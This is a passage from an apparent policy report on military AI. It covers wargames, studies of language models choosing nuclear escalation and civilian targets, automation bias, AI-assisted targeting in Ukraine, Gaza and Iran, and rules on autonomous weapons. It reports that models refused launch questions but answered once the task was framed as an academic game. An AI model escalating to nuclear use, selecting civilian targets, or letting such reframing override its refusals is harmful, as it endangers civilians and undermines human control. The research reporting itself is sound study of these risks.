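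The evidence is still one attack in one exercise, and the details come from the commander who won it. The scenario placed the American fleet inside the Gulf before play began, which stopped Red from attacking it on the way but also put it within range. The number of losses is disputed. A retired naval officer who assessed the hits found many more ships out of action than the controllers did. The controllers counted four destroyed, none of them a major warship, and Van Riper says they worked backwards from the number the Americans needed to continue. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders to Red's units directly, and later the controllers told the defenders of two islands to surrender, so events after that date provide little evidence about either side's methods.

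### RAND's game with thinking machines

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a game in which China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, and all sides had autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published an account of the moves in the game.

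1. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. It had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held an exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not work out what this meant, and the blockade failed.
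4. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
5. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at both allied fleets, which withdrew, and declared victory. The Americans said they would next have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

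RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the published moves offer little evidence of this. Blockades take days, and the allies themselves decided to sink the submarine. The Sasakawa account puts more weight on two other causes: nobody understood why the Chinese AI had ordered the blockade, and China could attack unmanned targets without feeling that it had done anything serious. One game is not enough to separate these causes. The machines were imaginary, so their behaviour reflects what the people in the room expected of machines.

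From the game, RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, as on the allied side, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. But the allies' caution let China set the pace.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models can play hundreds of games for the price of one human exercise. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Payne scored the actions, which ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, on a scale hidden from the models. Nuclear posturing scored 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Simulated accidents occasionally replaced a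 chosen action with a more violent one.

Nine games were open-ended, and twelve had a deadline after which the result was final.

| | Open-ended | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's highest action, median game | 175 | 900 |
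| GPT-5.2's games with tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and Claude never did. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The deadlines in the table set a last turn and did not reduce the time the models had to think before each move, so the table is not evidence that haste makes them aggressive. Payne's result concerns a losing player that must act before the game ends or accept defeat. A president who expects land-based missiles to be destroyed in their silos faces a similar choice. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change.

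Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, also Chinese. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, including GPT-5.2, which in Payne's games used tactical weapons whenever there was a deadline. The results seem to depend a great deal on whether a model is playing against an opponent or answering a question as an adviser.

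The models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect real doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate for three models, by four to eight percentage points.

The instability is more worrying for anyone who wants quick advice. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model gave a nuclear answer on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. If a model suggests a nuclear threat one time in five, and five staff officers each ask it the same question, the chance that at least one of them gets that suggestion is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Asking several times takes seconds and would expose the disagreement, but it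 would not expose bad advice that a model gives consistently. Gemini's answers were the most consistent, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) gave models a more ordinary command task, choosing actions, including targets, over several turns of a simulated conflict. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all selected civilian targets in some of the 90 simulations. LLaMA selected an average of 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average civilian harm score of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Testing only a model's early recommendations would therefore understate the civilian harm from its later ones.

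Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Drinkall compared the models with people. An earlier experiment compared models with 107 national security experts in a wargame of a US–China crisis. Payne summarises the result as models being significantly more aggressive, but the experimenters also reported considerable agreement between the two groups. Those models are now several generations old, so today's models may differ from experts by a different amount or in a different direction.

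### Is it the model or the game?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a crisis game with AI players between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. To the analysts' surprise, the players kept avoiding war, even after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

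League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objective and not from the model's character. They do not claim to know, because they ran only a few games and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. They propose running one model a few hundred times, varying the objective and the menu separately. They warn that repetition alone cannot reveal a bias, because a biased test can give the same wrong result every time.

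Small changes in wording also affect what models recommend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave nine models the same history of a contest between two invented countries, changing only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Refusals are therefore a poor safeguard in military software, because a developer can describe the task in whatever way gets an answer.

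### How people use a machine's advice

An erratic adviser would do less harm if people had the time and inclination to check its advice. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, those students noticed it about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one.

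Training does not necessarily prevent this. In a related simulator study, professional airline pilots received a false engine-fire warning that their other instruments contradicted. All 21 who faced it shut the engine down, although pilots had said beforehand that the warning alone would not be enough to justify doing so. Two-thirds of them later remembered a further sign of fire that never appeared, much as the crew of the Vincennes reported a descent that had not happened.

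Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice that the researchers attributed to a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A one-day introduction to AI might therefore make officers worse at using it. That inference is tentative, because the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than teaching anyone. Participants were also members of the public, and the researchers varied the difficulty of the task but not the time allowed.

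Time pressure affects decisions less consistently than the debate about machine speed suggests. Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz found in 1981 that people who had eight seconds to choose between gambles took fewer risks than people who had 32, and paid more attention to what they might lose. When Stephen Rice and colleagues had people search aerial photographs for targets with an automated aid, rushed participants relied on the aid more and performed better as a result. Relying on a machine makes sense when it is more accurate than a hurried person, but it is dangerous when an enemy has fooled the machine. Few published experiments test whether serving officers under time pressure check advice that is sometimes wrong.

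### From flash crash to flash war

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the dangers people associate with military AI. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which American regulators reconstructed as follows.

1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm's program started selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its rule was to sell in proportion to the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
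2. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, largely to one another.
3. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.
4. Prices fell so sharply that other firms' systems stopped trading, which left few buyers. The Dow Jones index was briefly down about 9 percent on the day.
5. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices soon recovered most of the loss.

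Each program followed a rule that had seemed reasonable to its owner, and none malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, but the rules reinforced one another. Prosecutors later charged a British trader whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure, so deception may have contributed too.

A flash war would start in the same way. One navy's drone follows a rival's ship because it is programmed to shadow intruders. The ship's software identifies the approach as hostile and jams the drone. The drone's network classifies the jamming as the start of an attack and sends more drones, and the ship fires. By the time either admiral hears of it, both sides have suffered losses and have reason to retaliate.

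Let r be the average number of hostile actions that each hostile action provokes. After n rounds of response, a single incident leads to

actions in round n = rⁿ

Suppose each action in a clash triggers r responses on average. If r is below 1, the clash dies out, however fast the machines are. If r is 1.5, it grows. When each response takes two minutes and commanders need ten minutes to step in, they face the fifth round, with about eight actions. When each response takes ten seconds, the seventeenth round, with nearly 1,000 actions, arrives in under three minutes. Speed reduces the time people have to stop a clash, but r determines whether it grows, so the rules that set r matter at least as much as speed.

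The analogy holds best where actions cost little and reach their targets instantly, as in cyberattacks and jamming. It is weaker for missiles and drones, which take minutes or hours to arrive and are limited in number. A shooting war also continues only if governments choose to continue it, and they may prefer to call the incident an accident.

In other respects war would be worse than a market. No outside authority could stop two navies the way the exchange could stop every trader at once, and a sinking could not be reversed the way exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash. Falling prices also attract buyers, who push the market back towards normal, whereas casualties tend to push governments towards escalation, as the first deaths did in RAND's game.

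### Have the remedies been tried?

Deliberate pauses have the best evidence. The five-second trading halt worked in 2010, though only because it applied to everyone. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people replaced ingredients in meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to wait for the AI's suggestion, or commit to their own answer first, accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the suggestion at once with an explanation. But participants liked these designs least, so a commander might well switch them off. A thirty-second wait is practical for a target list with a few entries a day, but it would take a third of the time a ship has against a sea-skimming missile.

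The record on firing thresholds is mixed. The US Army's 2003 order to keep Patriot launchers on standby was a kind of threshold, but it did not prevent a second friendly shootdown. RAND recommends evaluating new systems for their potential to escalate before forces use them. Engineers could estimate r by running two sides' rules against each other in simulation, but a navy can only guess at its rival's rules. CNAS (2024) proposes confidence-building measures between the United States and China for uncrewed systems, which might reduce the guessing. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, recommends mandatory human verification of lethal actions and independent boards to review failures, but tests neither.

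At least one study has directly tested restrained defaults, which make a system hold back unless someone tells it otherwise. In 2025 Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated an earlier language-model wargame with two simple, non-technical changes and substantially reduced escalation. League and Dawson's games also suggest that the goals designers give a model can matter more than the weapons it has. Offering peaceful options is not enough on its own, since Payne's models chose none of the eight concessions available.

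An opponent can also exploit restraint. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then showed it. The other models learned that they could safely escalate against it, and it lost all four games. A fair trial of a restrained default would therefore use an opponent who knows about the default and tries to exploit it.

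## Wars since 2022: faster targeting and what it achieved

Since 2022, officials and soldiers in Ukraine, Israel and the United States have said that software let them choose or attack targets faster. Such a claim may mean that less time passed between finding a target and firing, that the force hit more targets, or that the government achieved its war aims. People often cite shorter times or longer strike lists as if they proved that a war was going well.

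### Ukraine

Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) interviewed Ukrainian officers in 2022 about Russian artillery. A Russian battery with its own drone could fire on a target three to five minutes after the drone spotted it. When the sighting went through other channels, the delay was about half an hour. The Russians cut the delay by connecting one sensor directly to one battery, which takes no AI. Their missile strikes far behind the front were slower. According to RUSI, Russia attacked about three-quarters of Ukraine's fixed air defence sites in the first two days of the invasion but missed most of the batteries that had moved.

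Ukrainian crews used software to fire sooner. In GIS Arta, an observer enters the position of an enemy vehicle, and the program offers the target to a nearby gun, mortar or drone crew. The Times of London reported in May 2022 that this cut the time to fire from 20 minutes to one. The makers of Kropyva, a map program for tablets, claimed that a battery could be ready in three minutes and could answer enemy guns in thirty seconds, a tenth of the earlier time. Neither claim came with a count of missions, and neither figure includes the time spent finding the target.

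Both armies got faster, so neither gained as much tempo over the other as its own figures suggest. From 2023 both relied increasingly on small attack drones whose pilots steer by an onboard camera. At 100 kilometres an hour, such a drone needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres. Cutting the pilot's decision time from thirty seconds to fifteen shortens the whole attack by only about 4 percent.

Ammunition often mattered more than either side's decision time, because faster targeting helps little once a crew has run out of shells. RUSI estimated that in the summer of 2022 Russia fired about 20,000 shells a day and Ukraine about 6,000. In April 2024 General Christopher Cavoli, then the top US commander in Europe, told Congress that Russia was firing five shells for every Ukrainian one and might soon fire ten. Ukraine had lost the town of Avdiivka two months earlier, while short of shells.

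Jamming also undid gains in accuracy. Patt, who helped originate mosaic warfare, told Congress that Excalibur, a satellite-guided American shell, hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent six weeks later. RUSI reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, but that drones still caused about two-thirds of the damage to Russian equipment. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that software that steers drones through the last stretch of flight raises their success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If she is right, AI has helped most at the front by guiding drones to their targets after the link to the operator fails, and less by speeding up decisions.

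Infantry also adapted by spreading out in groups of two or three, and crews hid vehicles many kilometres back, so each side had fewer targets to hit quickly. Movement near the front became so dangerous that neither army could easily mass enough troops to break through.

There is good evidence that both sides made decisions faster, and drones clearly hit many targets. But Russia failed to overthrow the Ukrainian government in 2022, and Ukraine had not been able to retake the roughly one-fifth of the country that Russia held at the end of 2025. Speed may still have helped Ukraine survive. In May 2022 its artillery destroyed much of a Russian battalion at a crossing of the Siverskyi Donets river, and press reports credited the targeting software GIS Arta. A Ukrainian military engineer said that he had worked out beforehand where the Russians would build their bridge. If so, the artillery could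 have fired early even with a slow targeting process.

The new tools moved authority both down and up the chain of command. GIS Arta let an observer's request reach a gun without passing through a senior headquarters. But drone video also reached command posts in the rear, and analysts who visited them described senior officers directing small groups of soldiers by radio. Some control over long-range rockets was held outside Ukraine. The New York Times reported in 2025 that American officers in Wiesbaden, Germany, had passed target locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest" and had at first overseen every strike with HIMARS rocket launchers.

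### Gaza

Running out of targets was a bigger problem for Israel's military staff in Gaza than targets escaping. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year there, and that a machine produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. In November 2023 the military publicly described this system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), as a way to produce targets quickly. The software extracts intelligence and recommends a target, and an analyst is supposed to reach the same conclusion independently.

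Israel said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began on 7 October 2023, about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014 it struck between 5,000 and 6,000, roughly 100 to 120 a day. Nobody seriously disputes that Israel produced and hit targets faster than before, but accounts conflict on how people checked the targets.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that scored Gaza's residents by how closely their data resembled that of known militants.

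- At its peak, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.
- An earlier check of a few hundred cases had found it right about 90 percent of the time.
- One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.
- Another program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, where the military often bombed him.

The military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target and that officers assess the expected civilian harm before each strike.

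The two accounts agree that the system exists and that a person approved each attack, but they disagree about whether the approval involved any real checking. If the officers are right, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each took about 206 hours in total. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The 37,000 and 3,700 are counts of people marked, not people killed, and outsiders have no strike records that would settle the matter.

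In December 2024 The New York Times reported that within hours of Hamas's October 2023 attack, Israeli commanders had issued an order letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, which gave them much more latitude than in earlier wars. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said that it obeyed the law. The broader permission and faster targeting reinforced each other, because officers with only 50 targets would soon have had nothing to attack.

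Israel's stated aims were to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force and to free the hostages. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, Hamas was badly weakened but still armed and in control of part of Gaza. Negotiated exchanges freed most of the hostages who returned alive, and troops rescued eight. Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, died in October 2024 after soldiers on patrol came across him by chance. Gaza's health ministry, whose count does not separate fighters from civilians, had recorded more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025. In December 2026, disarming Hamas was still a goal for a planned multinational force, according to Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026).

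### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States has published more numbers about Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, than Israel has about Gaza. Caine gave the first day's count at a briefing on 2 March 2026, transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Later counts come from U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign. They appear in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) and CENTCOM's fact sheets for the first 13 days, the first 29 days and 6 April.

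| Time since the start on 28 February | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 250 |
| 6 days | More than 2,000 | About 190 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | About 570 |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

Most of the counts are minimums and some may have been out of date when officials gave them, so the averages are rough, but the first day still stands out. It reflects planning and preparation more than quick decisions. Caine said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against those targets. Over the previous thirty days the armed forces had moved carriers, tankers and hundreds of fighters into place. President Trump gave the final order more than nine hours before the first strikes.

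Decision speed is more likely to have mattered for targets that appeared during the fighting. On 8 April Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were of this kind and that forces had "immediately addressed" them, according to the Free Press Journal. That is about 30 percent, or roughly 105 a day. In a briefing transcript published by Iran Watch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed 200 such strikes in one night and explained that pilots receive the target, such as a launcher, after taking off. Neither official said how long it took to strike a target after detecting it, or how many attempts came too late.

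### What Maven did

Maven, the targeting software that the XVIII Airborne Corps had tried in its exercises, draws on more than 150 sources of data. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said on 11 March that AI tools could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, but that people would always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools. His spokesman, quoted in Jewish World Review, said AI did the initial screening so analysts could concentrate on verification.

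*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives a more specific account. Unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry said that staff had traditionally needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. *Beyond Targeting*, a report from the Georgetown centre where Probasco works, also cites press reports that Maven was a key reason the United States could sustain the pace. The evidence that Maven saved staff time is fairly good, but there is no public measurement of the savings, and the evidence covers only some of the work. According to Defense One, intelligence staff also have to build the database of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools, and a lawyer has to advise the commander.

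The software strengthened a senior headquarters, because CENTCOM's staff in Tampa could prepare more attacks without leaving the choice of targets to units nearer Iran. When a pilot received a new target in the air, someone else had selected it. Hegseth spoke of "maximum authorities" and no "stupid rules of engagement", but he did not say which officers had gained the power to approve what. Defense Department policy still required people to select every target.

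### Did the campaign reach its aims?

At the 2 March briefing, Hegseth listed the aims as destroying Iran's offensive missiles, its missile production and its navy, and keeping it from getting nuclear weapons. Caine added preventing Iran from projecting power beyond its borders. On 8 April, the first day of a two-week ceasefire, Hegseth declared a decisive military victory (Defense One, *Hegseth declares 'decisive military victory' in Iran, says U.S. is 'hanging around'*, 2026). In *Peace Through Strength* (2026), the White House claimed that strikes had destroyed most of Iran's offensive weapons and that it could no longer make ballistic missiles. Caine's figures, reported by PBS, were more careful. He said the campaign had destroyed 80 percent of Iran's air defence systems and attacked 90 percent of its weapons factories. Factories that were attacked may still work or be repairable.

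The best argument for the fast opening pace is the drop in Iran's rate of fire. *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs 2026) shows that Iranian missile and drone launches fell sharply in the first four days, and cites CENTCOM's figure that they were down more than 90 percent by 25 March. But if most of Iran's mobile launchers survived, as the CIA reportedly judged, the campaign suppressed Iran's fire without destroying its ability to resume.

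Planners had also hoped to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, according to the officials in the Los Angeles Times account. An Army report seen by CBS News calls Iran's attacks on US bases in the war's opening hours the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. Defenders intercepted most of them, but on 1 March an undetected drone killed six reservists at a command post in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The fast American opening strikes may have limited Iran's retaliation, but it was still heavy.

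Eight months after Hegseth declared victory, Iran was still projecting power at sea. CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December quotes Iran's top security official as saying that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. The ship-tracking company Kpler counted at least 19 attacks on vessels in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November. Trump argued that the US blockade of Iranian ports was enough and that he no longer needed a deal. Measured against the aims stated in March, the campaign badly damaged Iran's armed forces but did not stop Iran from threatening its neighbours and their trade.

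### The school in Minab

On the first morning, missiles destroyed a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. Within days, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. The Pentagon still had not released the findings when lawmakers demanded them in July.

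| Claim | Support | Denial or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| American Tomahawk missiles hit the school | Unnamed US officials involved in the inquiry | The US government has not accepted responsibility, and Trump has suggested Iran was to blame |
| More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children | Los Angeles Times | Iranian officials claimed 168 to 180 dead, and in March nobody independent had confirmed a figure |
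| The site was visibly a school | Satellite images showing walls separating it from the base by 2017 and play markings in 2018 | None known |
| CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry | Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| The strike was a war crime | UN investigators found "reasonable grounds" to conclude so | US officials say that they do not target civilians, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report |

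When Hegseth announced the inquiry, he said the United States never targets civilians (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). That is consistent with the officials' account, which describes a mistake. They said the site entered Maven with its old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, but Palantir says it is not responsible for finding faults in the underlying data. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that the software had not been built to perform.

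The school could not move, so deciding faster to attack it could not improve the chance of hitting it. According to the officials, planners had less time to finalise targets because the administration demanded an overwhelming first blow in late February. Planners might reasonably want to hit missile sites and command posts together, before Iran could react. But waiting until the second day to strike one more supposed naval building would have done much less harm than attacking a school.

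More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the targets. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. If each check takes an hour and each person works twelve hours a day, ten people could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight days, but one person would need about 83. No one on that team reviewed Minab, and the Los Angeles Times reports that nobody knows whether a review would have caught the error.

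Software might do such checks quickly. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says they have already caught some. A program that compared every target with recent satellite pictures could probably have flagged the play markings without taking much of the planners' time. Planners can therefore use the time that software saves on making a list to check targets better, but the officials describe a process at Minab that used it to strike more targets sooner.

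### Why these wars cannot isolate speed

Several things changed at once in each war. Israel sped up target production, loosened its rules and launched a much larger bombing campaign. The United States had Maven, but it also controlled the air over much of Iran, attacked Iranian communications and had prepared for months.

In Somalia, a before-and-after comparison can mislead in the other direction. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) says that civilian harm from US strikes there increased after Maven arrived in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. But Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The number of strikes that Maven aided is secret, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it.

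During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The attack probably would not have happened without Maven. However, a single case like this cannot show whether many such strikes together help to win a war.

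In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and in the same days Ukrainian troops lost most of their foothold in Russia's Kursk region. The episode is a poor natural experiment on the effect of decision speed, because Russian drones had already been attacking the road that supplied those troops, and the pause took away information without slowing anyone's decisions.

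Ukraine may be the best place to test what faster targeting achieves, because its drone units submit video of their hits to earn points towards new equipment. If they also recorded failed attacks and how long each approval took, analysts could compare the results of quick and slow approvals for the same kind of target, in the same sector and weeks. Analysts would still have to account for officers approving easy targets fastest.

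## Civilian and political control when time is short

Armed forces in a democracy fight within limits that elected leaders set. If an attack takes seconds from detection to firing, those leaders cannot take part in the decision to fire. Their control then depends on what they decided beforehand and what they can find out afterward.

### Four ways to control force

Legislatures decide whether to authorize wars. Presidents, prime ministers and defence ministers approve war plans and rules of engagement, which state when forces may fire. They also reserve decisions on some targets for themselves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. After an operation, legislatures, inspectors and courts review what happened.

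| Control | Time it usually takes | Effect when a decision takes seconds | What leaders can settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizing war | Days to months | Comes too late for the first exchange | When forces may defend themselves, and how soon the legislature must vote |
| Approving plans and rules | Weeks to months | Still works, because it comes first | Nearly everything |
| Reserving targets | Minutes to days | Fails unless the weapon can wait | Places and objects the weapon may not attack |
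| Reviewing afterwards | Months to years | Works only if somebody kept records | What each system must record |

Reserving targets is the only one of these controls that normally operates in the middle of a fight, so speed affects it most. Leaders can replace it with a ban, for example on any autonomous attack within a kilometre of a dam, but a ban also rules out strikes they would have approved. The New York Times reported in 2003 that commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above Rumsfeld's threshold and that he approved every one. A ban would have stopped all of these strikes. Rumsfeld's review may still have prevented others, because commanders may have kept back proposals they expected him to reject.

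After the strike on the school in Minab, Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams. With a log of each recommendation and how long a person spent on it, investigators could answer both questions in minutes. Review depends on such evidence, so leaders have to require the log before the war and let investigators see it.

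### Limits set before the fight

Supporters of control in advance can point out that political leaders have rarely chosen individual shots. The captain of the Vincennes fired under rules that officials had relaxed after the attack on the Stark, and those officials could have tightened them again. Supporters can also argue that approving a weapon's limits is the most deliberate form of political control, because leaders who write rules in peacetime can consult lawyers, hear objections and change their minds, while a minister phoned in the middle of a crisis can't.

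Suppose a defence minister lets autonomous drones hunt air defence radars. The order limits the attack to three types of radar, an area of 40 by 60 kilometres, six hours and 12 drones. The enemy then parks one of the radars beside a hospital, and in the second hour the two governments agree to a ceasefire. The minister foresaw neither event. If the drones have lost their communication links, they'll go on attacking.

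Critics who say nobody can write rules for every case are right about the list of radars, because a target description is only as good as its writer's foresight. The limits on time, area and number of attacks depend much less on foresight. Whatever goes wrong, the drones can make at most 12 attacks, inside the box, and they stop after six hours. These caps limit the damage from mistakes nobody imagined, though they also limit a successful attack. A minister who wants firm control should therefore care more about the caps than about the description. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended restrictions of this kind, along with bans on weapons whose effects people cannot predict and on autonomous weapons that target people.

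The second objection is about responsibility. If a drone hits the hospital, the minister can blame the commander who launched it, the commander can blame the engineers, and the engineers can blame the data. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes authority spreading across designers, commanders and operators as systems become more autonomous. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake by any of these people may not be a crime.

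Blurred responsibility is older than autonomy. People made every decision that led to the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, and nobody was punished. The United States paid the victims' families 61.8 million dollars in 1996 without admitting liability, so a state can compensate victims even when no individual is held to account. Governments could make responsibility clearer by requiring one named official to sign each set of limits. In a second article, Annett and Giordano propose records that auditors can check, and compulsory human approval when a conflict reaches defined escalation thresholds. Requiring approval would bring back the delay that autonomy was meant to remove, so it suits a decision to widen a war better than a ship's defence against a missile.

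### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon explained in 2023 that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon. Annett and Giordano write that it mandates human involvement in all engagements, which is true only if designing a weapon or authorizing its use beforehand counts as involvement.

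Most of the directive concerns decisions made long before a fight:

- Designers must show that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.
- Testers must try it in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt.
- Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff takes part both times.
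- A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the expected targets requires a new review.

Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at objects instead of people. This exemption covers weapons like Phalanx and fits the record of air defence fairly well.

The directive does not cover cyber operations, where machines act fastest, or software that is not itself a weapon, such as Maven. In the Iran campaign, staff chose targets with Maven's help and ships fired guided missiles at them. The directive treats those missiles as semi-autonomous weapons, which need no senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software kill chain as a weapon system. That would extend the rules to the stage where the Minab error apparently occurred,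 but reviewers would have to examine software that changes every few weeks.

### How American policy changed in 2026

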